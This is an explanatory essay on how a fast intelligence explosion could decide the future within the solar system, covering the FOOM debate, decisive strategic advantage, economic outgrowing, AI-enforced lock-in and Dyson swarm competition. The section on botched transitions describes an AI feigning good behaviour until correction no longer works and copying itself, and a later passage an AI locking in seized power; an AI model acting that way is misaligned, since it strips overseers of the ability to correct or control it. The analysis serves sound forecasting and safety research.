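# Rapid AI self-improvement and the solar system: what could go wrong before interstellar expansion matters

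## Fast AI progress and the distances of space

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that capabilities far beyond human level arrive within years or less. Nobody has seen a full one. If it comes, it will begin in data centres on Earth, and it may end before any spacecraft could reach another star. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest one, and Voyager 1, the fastest probe now leaving the solar system, would take about 75,000 years. Many people who think about the far future expect that humans or their machines could in time spread through much of the universe. If an intelligence explosion is fast, events in our solar system over a few years could decide whether that happens and who or what does the spreading.

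### From Good to the FOOM debate

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the core of the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once people have a machine good enough to design a better one, they can set it to that work, and an "explosion" follows. Good thought this could end in utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

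In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

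Good got the date wrong, and his "unquestionably" was too confident. His argument makes it plausible that improvement continues past the human level, but it doesn't establish how fast. A machine that surpassed its designers might need ten years to produce a successor one per cent better, in which case there would be no intelligence explosion.

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog, in large part about how fast AI would progress. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. The onomatopoeic word in its title, "foom", stuck as an informal name for a very fast intelligence explosion, one that lasts from days to a few years.

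Yudkowsky argued that in nearly all earlier progress, whatever did the improving stayed almost fixed while its products accumulated. Brains did not redesign the process of natural selection that produced them, and people invented writing and science with brains built like those of the first farmers. An AI able to rewrite its own code, including the part that does the rewriting, would have no such fixed part, so he saw little reason to project the old growth curves onto it.

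Hanson's counter-example was an imaginary firm, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses them to improve the same tools, and plans to continue in private until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who planned to build tools for building better tools. His team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

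Hanson also looked at the three jumps in world growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals outright. Farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh, an early home of the Industrial Revolution, gained some advantage but did not take over the world. Hanson thought the advantage of going first had shrunk mainly because know-how leaked more easily.

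Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about how much growth to expect and how quickly. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, some sixty doublings, in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right, except perhaps for the tail end. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology (machinery that builds at the scale of molecules), and further gains after that. His argument would still hold, he said, if the FOOM took two years. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether one project could outrun everybody else put together.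 In a live debate in 2011, Hanson said there was a small chance of this and that somebody ought to be working on it.

Both writers used "local" to describe an explosion that happens inside a single project rather than across the world economy. On the scale of the solar system, both of their scenarios are local. Even the slower one is fast, since the projection from past growth that Yudkowsky was attacking had the world economy doubling about once a month.

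### How the loop runs

Researchers hand part of AI research to AI systems, which write code, run experiments and check results. This work yields better software, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who find the next improvement sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems, the potential workforce for this research, is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans.

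Diminishing returns slow progress. In almost every field, researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further step takes more effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse, following economists, call "fishing out". A thousand researchers working in parallel also make less than a thousand times as much progress as one, because they get in each other's way ("stepping on toes").

A small model makes the contest between these forces easier to see. Let I be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and let S be the efficiency of the software, measured by how many AI researchers of a given skill the existing chips can run. Suppose that each doubling of I brings r doublings of S, so that S grows as I^r. Once AI does all the research, new effort arrives in proportion to S, which gives dI/dt ∝ I^r. Everything then hangs on r:

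- At r = 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as long as the one before, and the burst fades.
- At r = 1, doublings come at regular intervals.
- At r = 2, each doubling takes about 70 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the model fits infinitely many into less than four months, which only means that some limit outside the model has to stop the process.

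Past research on software gives a rough idea of r. MacAskill and Moorhouse read the estimates as showing that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled software performance, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. The ceiling looks distant, since on some measures today's language models use about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does by adulthood. But real AI research also includes choosing what to work on, coordinating with other teams and waiting days for experiments to finish, and extra thinking does little to shorten the wait.

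Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, has modelled how strong the loop would be and how long it would last. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, he estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. Three years of progress in one would be a huge acceleration by ordinary standards, but still far slower than a FOOM that takes a week.

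By late 2026, the early stages of AI self-improvement had begun. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's AI, writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running models, and that the company still calls humans central to the work. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published the closest thing to an outside audit, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D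 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without human involvement, had not arrived when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June.

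Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. It said the information could speed up other developers. This slightly supports Yudkowsky, since Hanson had counted on leaks to keep any one project from getting far ahead. Hanson can reply that OpenAI's agents are doing the same kind of work a few miles away.

### Software, technology, industry

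If r stays above one for many doublings, the result is a software explosion. This could be the fastest stage because it runs on existing chips and needs no new factories.

A technology explosion is a large and sustained rise in the pace of technological progress across fields, as AI systems take up research beyond AI itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total research effort must grow about 600-fold to get a century of progress in a decade. On the trends of early 2025, AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, with a tenfold gain from running models more efficiently multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain from more chips. In their conservative case, it grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, which still multiplies it by about ten million in a decade.

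MacAskill and Moorhouse judge a century's worth of progress in a decade more likely than not. The obvious objection is that thinking does not replace experiments, since drug trials take time and laboratories need equipment. They answer that some fields can advance quickly while others stall, that simulation can replace part of the physical work, and that a vast amount of AI thinking would go into designing the best possible experiments. Their answer is more convincing for mathematics and computer science than for heavy engineering, which includes spacecraft and orbital power stations.

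Institutions would not speed up to match AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum.

In an industrial explosion, robots, factories and power supplies build more of themselves, and the time they take to double in number (the doubling time) keeps getting shorter. Machines have never grown this way because people still have to run them, and the number of people grows slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this limit to disappear once AI can replace human guidance and robots can replace human physical labor. Growth would start gradually, since humans would have to help build the first capable robots.

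This stage gives industry a reason to leave the planet. Industry has plenty of room to grow at first, because sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the world's oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times present energy use. But all the energy industry uses ends up as heat. Fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

### Distances and energies

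| Quantity | Size | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Light from Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | An operator on Earth can steer a machine there with a lag of under three seconds |
| Light from Earth to Neptune, the outermost planet | About 4 hours | A command and its reply take a working day |
| Light to the nearest star, Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | A command and its reply take eight and a half years |
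| Light across the Milky Way | About 100,000 years | Some twenty times the length of written history |
| Light to the edge of the reachable universe | It never quite arrives | The edge is now roughly 16.5 billion light-years away |
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^26 watts | About 19 trillion times present human energy use |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 watts | About one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output |
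| Present human energy use | About 2 × 10^13 watts | Roughly 0.01 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth |

The reachable universe is everywhere that something leaving Earth now could ever reach, given the speed of light and the expansion of space. Expansion carries distant galaxies away, so light that sets out today towards the edge keeps getting closer to it but never arrives. The reachable universe contains about ten billion galaxies.

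Light from Earth takes about four hours to reach Neptune and just over four years to reach Proxima Centauri, about nine thousand times as long. A government or an AI on Earth could hear of trouble anywhere among the planets and send orders the same day, even if its ships took far longer. It could not run another star system this way, because each message would take years to arrive. The distance would also delay the effects of a FOOM on other star systems. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light, far faster than anything yet built, would take around a decade to reach the ten nearest star systems. A FOOM lasting two years would be over before such a probe, launched at its start, was halfway to the nearest star.

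The energy rows show how much there is to compete for close to home. From present human energy use to the whole output of the Sun is about 44 doublings, and nearly all of that growth would have to happen off the Earth. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give the Earth's share of sunlight as "two-billionths", about four times too high; the true figure only strengthens their point that industry in space could dwarf industry on the ground.)

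### What a botched transition is

A transition to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is botched if it ends in extinction, AI takeover or permanent rule by a small group.

In an AI takeover, AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests disempower the people trying to control them. Developers now correct the bad behaviour they can see. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a system smarter than its overseers could reason that it should behave well until correction no longer works, and by then it may have made many copies of itself. Some humans might survive a takeover, or none might.

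People can also cause extinction, using weapons that AI makes possible. These include engineered pathogens that lie dormant while they spread, nuclear arsenals enlarged by a much bigger industrial base, and armed drones the size of insects, small enough that one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Rapid change could also make people more likely to use such weapons. For example, a state that expects its rival to acquire a working missile defence has a motive to strike first.

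A small group could gain permanent rule even if its AI systems work as intended. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, who may desert. Machines that always obey orders would end that dependence. They could also keep enforcing the regime's principles after the dictator dies, because people can store and copy an AI's values unchanged, so the regime might last for an extremely long time.

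MacAskill and Moorhouse would object to a list this short. They argue against treating the outcome as all or nothing, and they think society could avoid every outcome listed here and still do badly, for instance by creating enormous numbers of digital minds without settling whether they can suffer. The listed outcomes would still be the hardest to reverse, though they differ in what they would leave behind. A lethal pandemic might leave no civilisation in the solar system, whereas a takeover or a seizure of power would leave one with all the technology of the explosion, and nothing obvious would stop it from expanding beyond the solar system.

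### Three meanings of "confined to the solar system"

Someone who says that the danger is confined to the solar system may be making any of these claims:

- The decisive events are local. Example: an AI takes control of the world's governments and factories within a year, before any ship could have reached another star.
- The harm is local. Example: an engineered pathogen kills everyone on Earth, and nothing from Earth ever disturbs another star system.
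- The useful remedies are local. Example: governments can agree to forbid a launch, but nobody can catch a probe that left last year at close to the speed of light.

None of these implies the others. An AI that seizes the Earth in a year and then sends probes to other galaxies has won locally, but the harm may reach as far as the probes do. A war between star systems ten thousand years from now would be distant, but the last good chance to prevent it might be for people on Earth to adopt rules before the first probes leave.

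The claim about harm also depends on what counts as harm. If everyone on Earth dies, no inhabitant of another star system loses anything they had. But the societies that humans might have founded there will never exist, and some philosophers consider that a far larger loss than the deaths on Earth.

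## The view that the outcome is decided on Earth within a few years

On this view, the contest for the far future ends before anything from Earth reaches another star. A government, a company, a small group or an AI system gains control of Earth during an intelligence explosion, makes that control permanent, and chooses what later spreads to the stars, if anything does.

For the outcome to be decided on Earth within a few years, three things have to be true. The intelligence explosion, or takeoff, has to end before anything at another star could affect it, one party's lead has to become total, and that party has to be able to keep control for a very long time. If the takeoff is fast, physics makes the first condition almost certain. The other two depend on economics, politics and computer security, and people disagree about them a great deal.

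### The light-speed argument

Nothing travels faster than light, so in T years an event can affect only what is within T light years of it. Suppose an intelligence explosion begins in a data centre and somebody controls the world T years later. If T is less than 4.2, no signal, probe or refugee from the explosion will have reached Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, or any star beyond it. The winner's orders would reach any planet in the solar system within hours.

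The 4.2-year limit is stricter than the argument needs. Suppose some people flee to Proxima when the explosion starts, hoping to send help back. Even at the speed of light, Earth would be on its own for the eight and a half years of the round trip. At a tenth of the speed of light, the round trip takes more than 80 years. So a takeoff lasting ten or twenty years would probably also end without interference from another star. (Aliens could be an exception, but only if they had sent something before the explosion began.)

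This shows that the events would happen on Earth, but not that they would decide the long-run outcome. A two-year scramble between the United States and China that ended in stalemate would also happen on Earth, and it would leave that outcome open. Nor does this show that the harm would stay on Earth.

### From a lead to world domination

The usual term for a lead large enough to decide the outcome is "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), an actor has this advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Such an actor might still not dominate the world, because it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or it might try and fail.

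If it succeeds, the result could be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a democratic world republic could each be one. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but added that a world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. An early takeoff matters so much because, while no such colonies exist, whoever controls the Earth has no outside rivals. If a singleton turns out badly, no other state can invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live.

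The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Scott Alexander makes the same comparison in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and adds that a country with such a lead has a strong incentive to use it before its rival catches up. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to use its lead against the Soviet Union, but the monopoly ended without the United States doing so.

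It isn't clear that the United States would have won. A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, pointed out that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Losing a few cities would probably not have crippled it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different doubt in the same discussion. He argued that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces, and governments could confiscate its assets. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Short of that, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.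 His argument is less reassuring now that budgets have grown. A company that spends a hundred billion dollars a year would need only a 100-fold gain to match a billion-dollar project that became 10,000 times as productive.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that the jump need not be so sudden. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he restated the argument and then explained what was wrong with it. The argument was that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead was plausibly enough to overpower a rival. If AI changes the world 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did, and the necessary lead shrinks in proportion, then a lead of four months to three years would be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common today.

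His mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, if every project keeps its discoveries secret, the leader pulls ahead in ideas while its lead in time stays the same. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries that everyone can use, its lead in time shrinks greatly as general progress speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that decisive leads become less likely the more widely the takeoff is spread across projects. He still thought a decisive lead was "probably" more likely this time than in past accelerations, because spying and leaks would not speed up as much as AI research.

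### Outgrowing the rest of the world

If growth accelerates enough, a country that stays the same number of months or years ahead of its rivals can still gain an overwhelming lead. Tom Davidson worked out the economics in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If the country leading in AI grew until everyone else's output was trivial by comparison, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

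Economies have recently grown at a roughly constant rate, doubling about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson expects an industrial explosion to end this, because an economy could then spend its output on making more workers, and bigger economies would grow faster. (Most economists, he notes, do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.) The simplest equation with this property is

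dY/dt = kY²

where Y is a country's output and k is a constant. Its solution, which Davidson uses for his graphs, is

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start. Take k = 0.01, measure time in years, and let two countries that do not trade start with outputs of 1 and 0.8.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Time until the leader's output next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
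| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 50 years |
| 50 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 25 years |
| 90 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 5 years |
| 99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 | 6 months |
| 99.9 | 1,000 | 3.98 | 251 | 18 days |

The follower always reaches each level of output exactly 25 years after the leader. For most of a century this hardly matters. Then the leader grows so fast that a 25-year lag becomes an enormous gap in output. In year 95.8, the leader's output is about 7 times the follower's. A radio message sent towards Proxima at that point would arrive in year 100, when the formula gives the leader infinite output.

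Real output can't be infinite, so the leader's growth must eventually hit a limit. The follower reaches the same limit 25 years later, and the gap closes. To stay ahead, the leader has to use those 25 years to hold the follower back or to claim resources the follower will never get, such as the Sun's energy.

Davidson considers four objections. One is that countries trade, so the unit that grows is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off, the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A would-be leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Davidson finds this plausible. The United States and its allies already have more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he reckons that a similar rise would take the United States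 to about 70 per cent. (A quarter cannot literally grow eightfold. But if the ratio of American output to everyone else's goes from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share is 73 per cent.)

No country is self-sufficient, either. The United States could not make advanced chips alone without first rediscovering what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would keep that share. It would make up the loss in about 19 months if its output doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

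The objection that worries Davidson most is technological diffusion, the spread of know-how from leaders to followers. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technologies that others had worked out. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose as the model did more computation. When a leader sells access to an AI, rivals can train on its outputs, and they can take apart any robots the leader sells.

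The leading country might even help the technology spread. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. American AI systems would tell workers in German factories how to build better robots, and those robots would build the next generation there too. An American government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid such sales, which would make the United States poorer for a while and might send the business to Chinese companies.

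Davidson thinks a government could do this only with a large, well-coordinated effort. He thinks a small group might do it by seizing power in the United States and using obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. More probably, the United States and its allies might extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or China might lead a bloc of its own. He is "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep an American-led bloc below 90 per cent of world output. This uncertainty weakens the case a good deal, since diffusion ended earlier leads.

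His last objection is that outgrowing others sets a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can later outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to start. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop part of it from breaking away. Members might also bind themselves with AI-enforced commitments, or take the risk.

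A single company would find it harder. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on frontier AI for a limited time and acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. The company would have to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world in nine months, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that the doubling time just after AI matches human workers is about a year, so he would bet against the company succeeding. He later added that its chances look better if a software explosion comes first.

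Davidson deliberately leaves out war, which is a large omission. A country that expects to become irrelevant has a reason to attack while it still can. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that a race driven by hopes of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is a serious danger to the United States. A country with 1 per cent of world output could still own enough nuclear warheads to destroy its rival's cities, so complete domination would require some way to neutralise them.

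### When an early lead lasts

Davidson leaves open whether diffusion or feedback would win. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the research organisation RAND, put both into one model with two blocs, a leader and a follower. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) here means AI that can do any job a human can. Leaving out hardware and the initial head start, the core of the model is a pair of equations:

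dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

Here x is the gap in the quality of the two blocs' AI, and z is the gap in how widely they use it. λx and λz are the rates at which each gap would grow on its own, or shrink if negative. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how strongly better AI leads to wider use.

Even if both gaps tend to close, because the follower copies the leader's technology and the leader runs out of new uses for it, the lead can still grow if βρ is greater than λx times λz. In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.2 and both feedbacks, β and ρ, are 0.9. βρ is then 0.81 and the product of the λs is 0.04, so the lead grows even though the technology leaks quickly. In another, both λs are −0.25 and the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1. βρ is then 0.005 and the product of the λs is 0.0625, so the lead fades. Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion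 with a positive λx, which means that a gap in AI quality widens itself further. The lead then grows whatever the other numbers are.

Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and a head start of three months to two years. The lead faded in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responded. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was still growing after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. Of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 96 per cent included an intelligence explosion.

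These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, so about five runs in eight contain an intelligence explosion from the outset. If λx cannot be positive, those runs should be excluded. Of the roughly 1,500 that remain, 82 end in a 100-fold gap, or about one in eighteen. The model therefore supports the idea that an intelligence explosion would make an early lead last, but gives much less support to the idea that AI would do so without one.

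In a shorter article of the same name, Sytsma gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. Some runs reach that gap in three years, but only the fastest do so within the 4.2-year limit. In a ten-year run, a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light could reach Proxima and radio home, but it would have almost no time to build anything that affected the contest.

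Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger of his two policies combined tight controls on advanced chips with measures to slow the leader's construction of new hardware. In its most forceful form, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12 per cent of the cases with one. Acting earlier usually helped more than acting more forcefully. If this is right, a follower facing an intelligence explosion has to act before it can be sure that one is under way.

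The model assumes that AI systems do what their owners want, and it leaves out alliances and war. It is also about income, which is not the same as power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI first "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to find valuable tasks for which AGI was cheaper than the alternatives, and its attempts to turn AGI into power might sometimes fail. This objection is reasonable if the leading state has two or three times its rival's income, but a state with 100 times its rival's income can afford many failed attempts.

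### How AI could make the outcome permanent

Past empires lost power even when they had no equal, because rulers died, their heirs wanted different things, officials rebelled, and foreigners invented better weapons. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "AGI and Lock-in" that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change. They define lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run.

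Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, retells their argument through a world power that wants to enforce a constitution for ever. It would take four steps:

1. Train an AI that understands the constitution and has its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give this AI the means to enforce it, for example by having every military and police robot obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AI. The robots would also watch for anyone trying to build disloyal ones.
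3. Store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the working AI systems learn and change, reload the original from time to time and have it check that they still hold to their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. Human institutions can't consult their dead founders, so each generation of judges learns the founders' intentions from the one before, and small misreadings build up.

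Stored copies need not drift in this way. Suppose each bit of a stored copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted between checks. If a system keeps three copies and restores each bit by majority vote, an error gets through only when at least two copies are corrupted at the same bit. The probability of this is about three in a trillion for any given bit, and more copies reduce it further. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent opposition could interrupt such an institution, and a singleton would have no outside opponents.

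The scheme doesn't require a world government. One country could use it at home, and two countries could use it to enforce a treaty, provided each could verify the goals of the other's AI. A dictator could use it with an AI trained to imitate the dictator's personality. An AI that had seized power could use it to preserve its goals, whatever they were.

A regime also does not need the finished system on its first day. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to become secure for another 20, and then uses those 20 to become secure for another 40. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the government's chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, its chance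 of surviving 20 periods is only 12 per cent.

Almost nothing in history has lasted this way, which is a reason to doubt that anything will. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still settles in one slot. He thinks the causes of past change, such as death, new inventions and foreign rivals, could all weaken after an intelligence explosion. This makes permanence possible, but it doesn't show that the risk of losing power would fall fast enough for that power to last.

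The first step is probably the weakest. If developers misjudge what the AI wants, the copies and checks will preserve their mistake as faithfully as they would have preserved the constitution. The original might also provide no useful guidance in situations its makers never imagined. A ruler who knew this might hesitate to hand over the army. But the outcome could still be decided early if this step failed, since an AI with the wrong goals and control of the army could make those goals permanent.

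MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much is still open, will fall by about a third this century. On that estimate, most of what matters would still be undecided in 2100.

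## The view that control of the Sun's energy decides the outcome

Suppose that after an intelligence explosion, several states still have their armies and AI systems, and none can dominate the others. They are all running out of room to grow on Earth, and the largest resource still within reach is the Sun's energy. To collect it, they would build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

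Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, thinks such a swarm could decide the long-run future. He describes three contests. In the first, somebody may gain control of the Earth's resources, probably by controlling the most powerful AI or mastering self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the competitors compete for the Sun's resources, first through a Dyson swarm and, much later, by lifting matter out of it to use as fuel. If nobody wins that contest either, they move on to the galaxy.

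Stone guesses that about 70 per cent of the long-term future will be determined on Earth, about 30 per cent around the Sun, and almost none of it later. Taken literally, this means that if nobody wins on Earth, somebody is nearly certain to win around the Sun, which is a much stronger claim than his arguments support. The numbers make more sense as shares of the cases in which somebody wins. If the chance of a winner on Earth is 50 per cent, the 70:30 split gives about a 21 per cent chance of a winner around the Sun and leaves about 29 per cent for futures in which nobody ever wins. Stone thinks those futures would go badly because the rivalry would spread across the galaxy.

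He also thinks the second contest could start within 5 to 20 years.

### Why the Sun would come before the stars

Stone gives the later contest so little weight because he thinks the Sun is the best place from which to reach other stars. He imagines two actors around 2040, after an intelligence explosion, who both want to claim as many stars as they can. One sends a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, to mine the asteroids there, build a Dyson swarm and use its energy to launch more spacecraft. The other does the same in our solar system.

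The actor bound for Alpha Centauri has to travel without a swarm to power the trip. It could push a light sail with a large array of lasers, as the Breakthrough Starshot project planned to do, and use lasers to slow the craft at the other end. But the beam has to start in the solar system, where the rival is getting stronger every year. The craft would never reach its planned speed if the rival blocked the beam early, and it would be unable to brake and would shoot past its target if the rival blocked the beam late.

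Rockets, the alternative, are very expensive for such a journey, and Stone says cutting the travel time far below 100 years would be extremely hard. The actor who stayed at home could launch decades later and still arrive first. If it took 40 years to build its swarm and then used it to launch a probe at a tenth of the speed of light, the probe would reach Alpha Centauri in about year 84, some 16 years before a rocket that took 100 years.

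This is a good argument about what an ambitious actor should do first, but a weaker one for the claim that whoever holds the Sun's energy can control who leaves the solar system. A blockade has to catch every departure, and a single self-replicating probe might be enough to break it, because such a spacecraft builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. The swarm's owner could send faster probes after it, but would then be in a race between stars, which control of the Sun was supposed to prevent. With more than two actors, some might also help whoever is trying to leave, in order to weaken the swarm's owner.

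If Stone is right, the decisive events happen within the solar system, but the harm spreads beyond it because the winner chooses what goes to other stars. Useful remedies would also have to happen within the solar system, and early. Stone wants people who care about the far future to work in the space industry and influence the rules for asteroid mining, solar power in space and manufacturing in orbit before anybody starts building a swarm.

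### How much energy a small part of a swarm would collect

Even a partial swarm around the Sun could matter. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^23 watts, which is about 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth and about 19 billion times present human energy use. Stone says that 0.1 per cent of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, which is wrong on either of these obvious readings. The figure would be right only if "Earth" meant about 5.4 × 10^14 watts, some 27 times what people use and a third of one per cent of the sunlight that arrives.

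The argument still holds with the corrected, smaller ratio. The owner of a thousandth of a swarm would have millions of times more energy than anybody could collect on the ground, and industry on Earth would overheat the planet long before it closed the gap. A thousandth of a swarm is also only ten doublings away from a complete one.

But energy gives its owner control only if the owner can turn it into computation, weapons or more machines, which also takes materials. Stone suggests lasers and kinetic missiles (projectiles that destroy by impact), but he says it is unclear exactly how the owner of a swarm would defeat a rival.

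### What a head start is worth

The first collectors would power the mining and refining of asteroids, which would provide material for more collectors. Stone estimates that four years after somebody starts this loop, their collecting area would be about 80 times its original size, and after five years about 150 times. If the first mover had spent $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need to invest $40 billion to draw level, and one starting five years later would need $75 billion.

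A large state could raise $40 billion. Building and launching 80 times as much hardware in a short time would be harder, and Stone thinks it might be impossible.

In his figures, the expansion slows down. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months. At that pace, the area would be about 240 times the original after five years, but his figure is 150, so it less than doubles in the fifth year. If growth kept slowing like this, a head start would be worth less and less.

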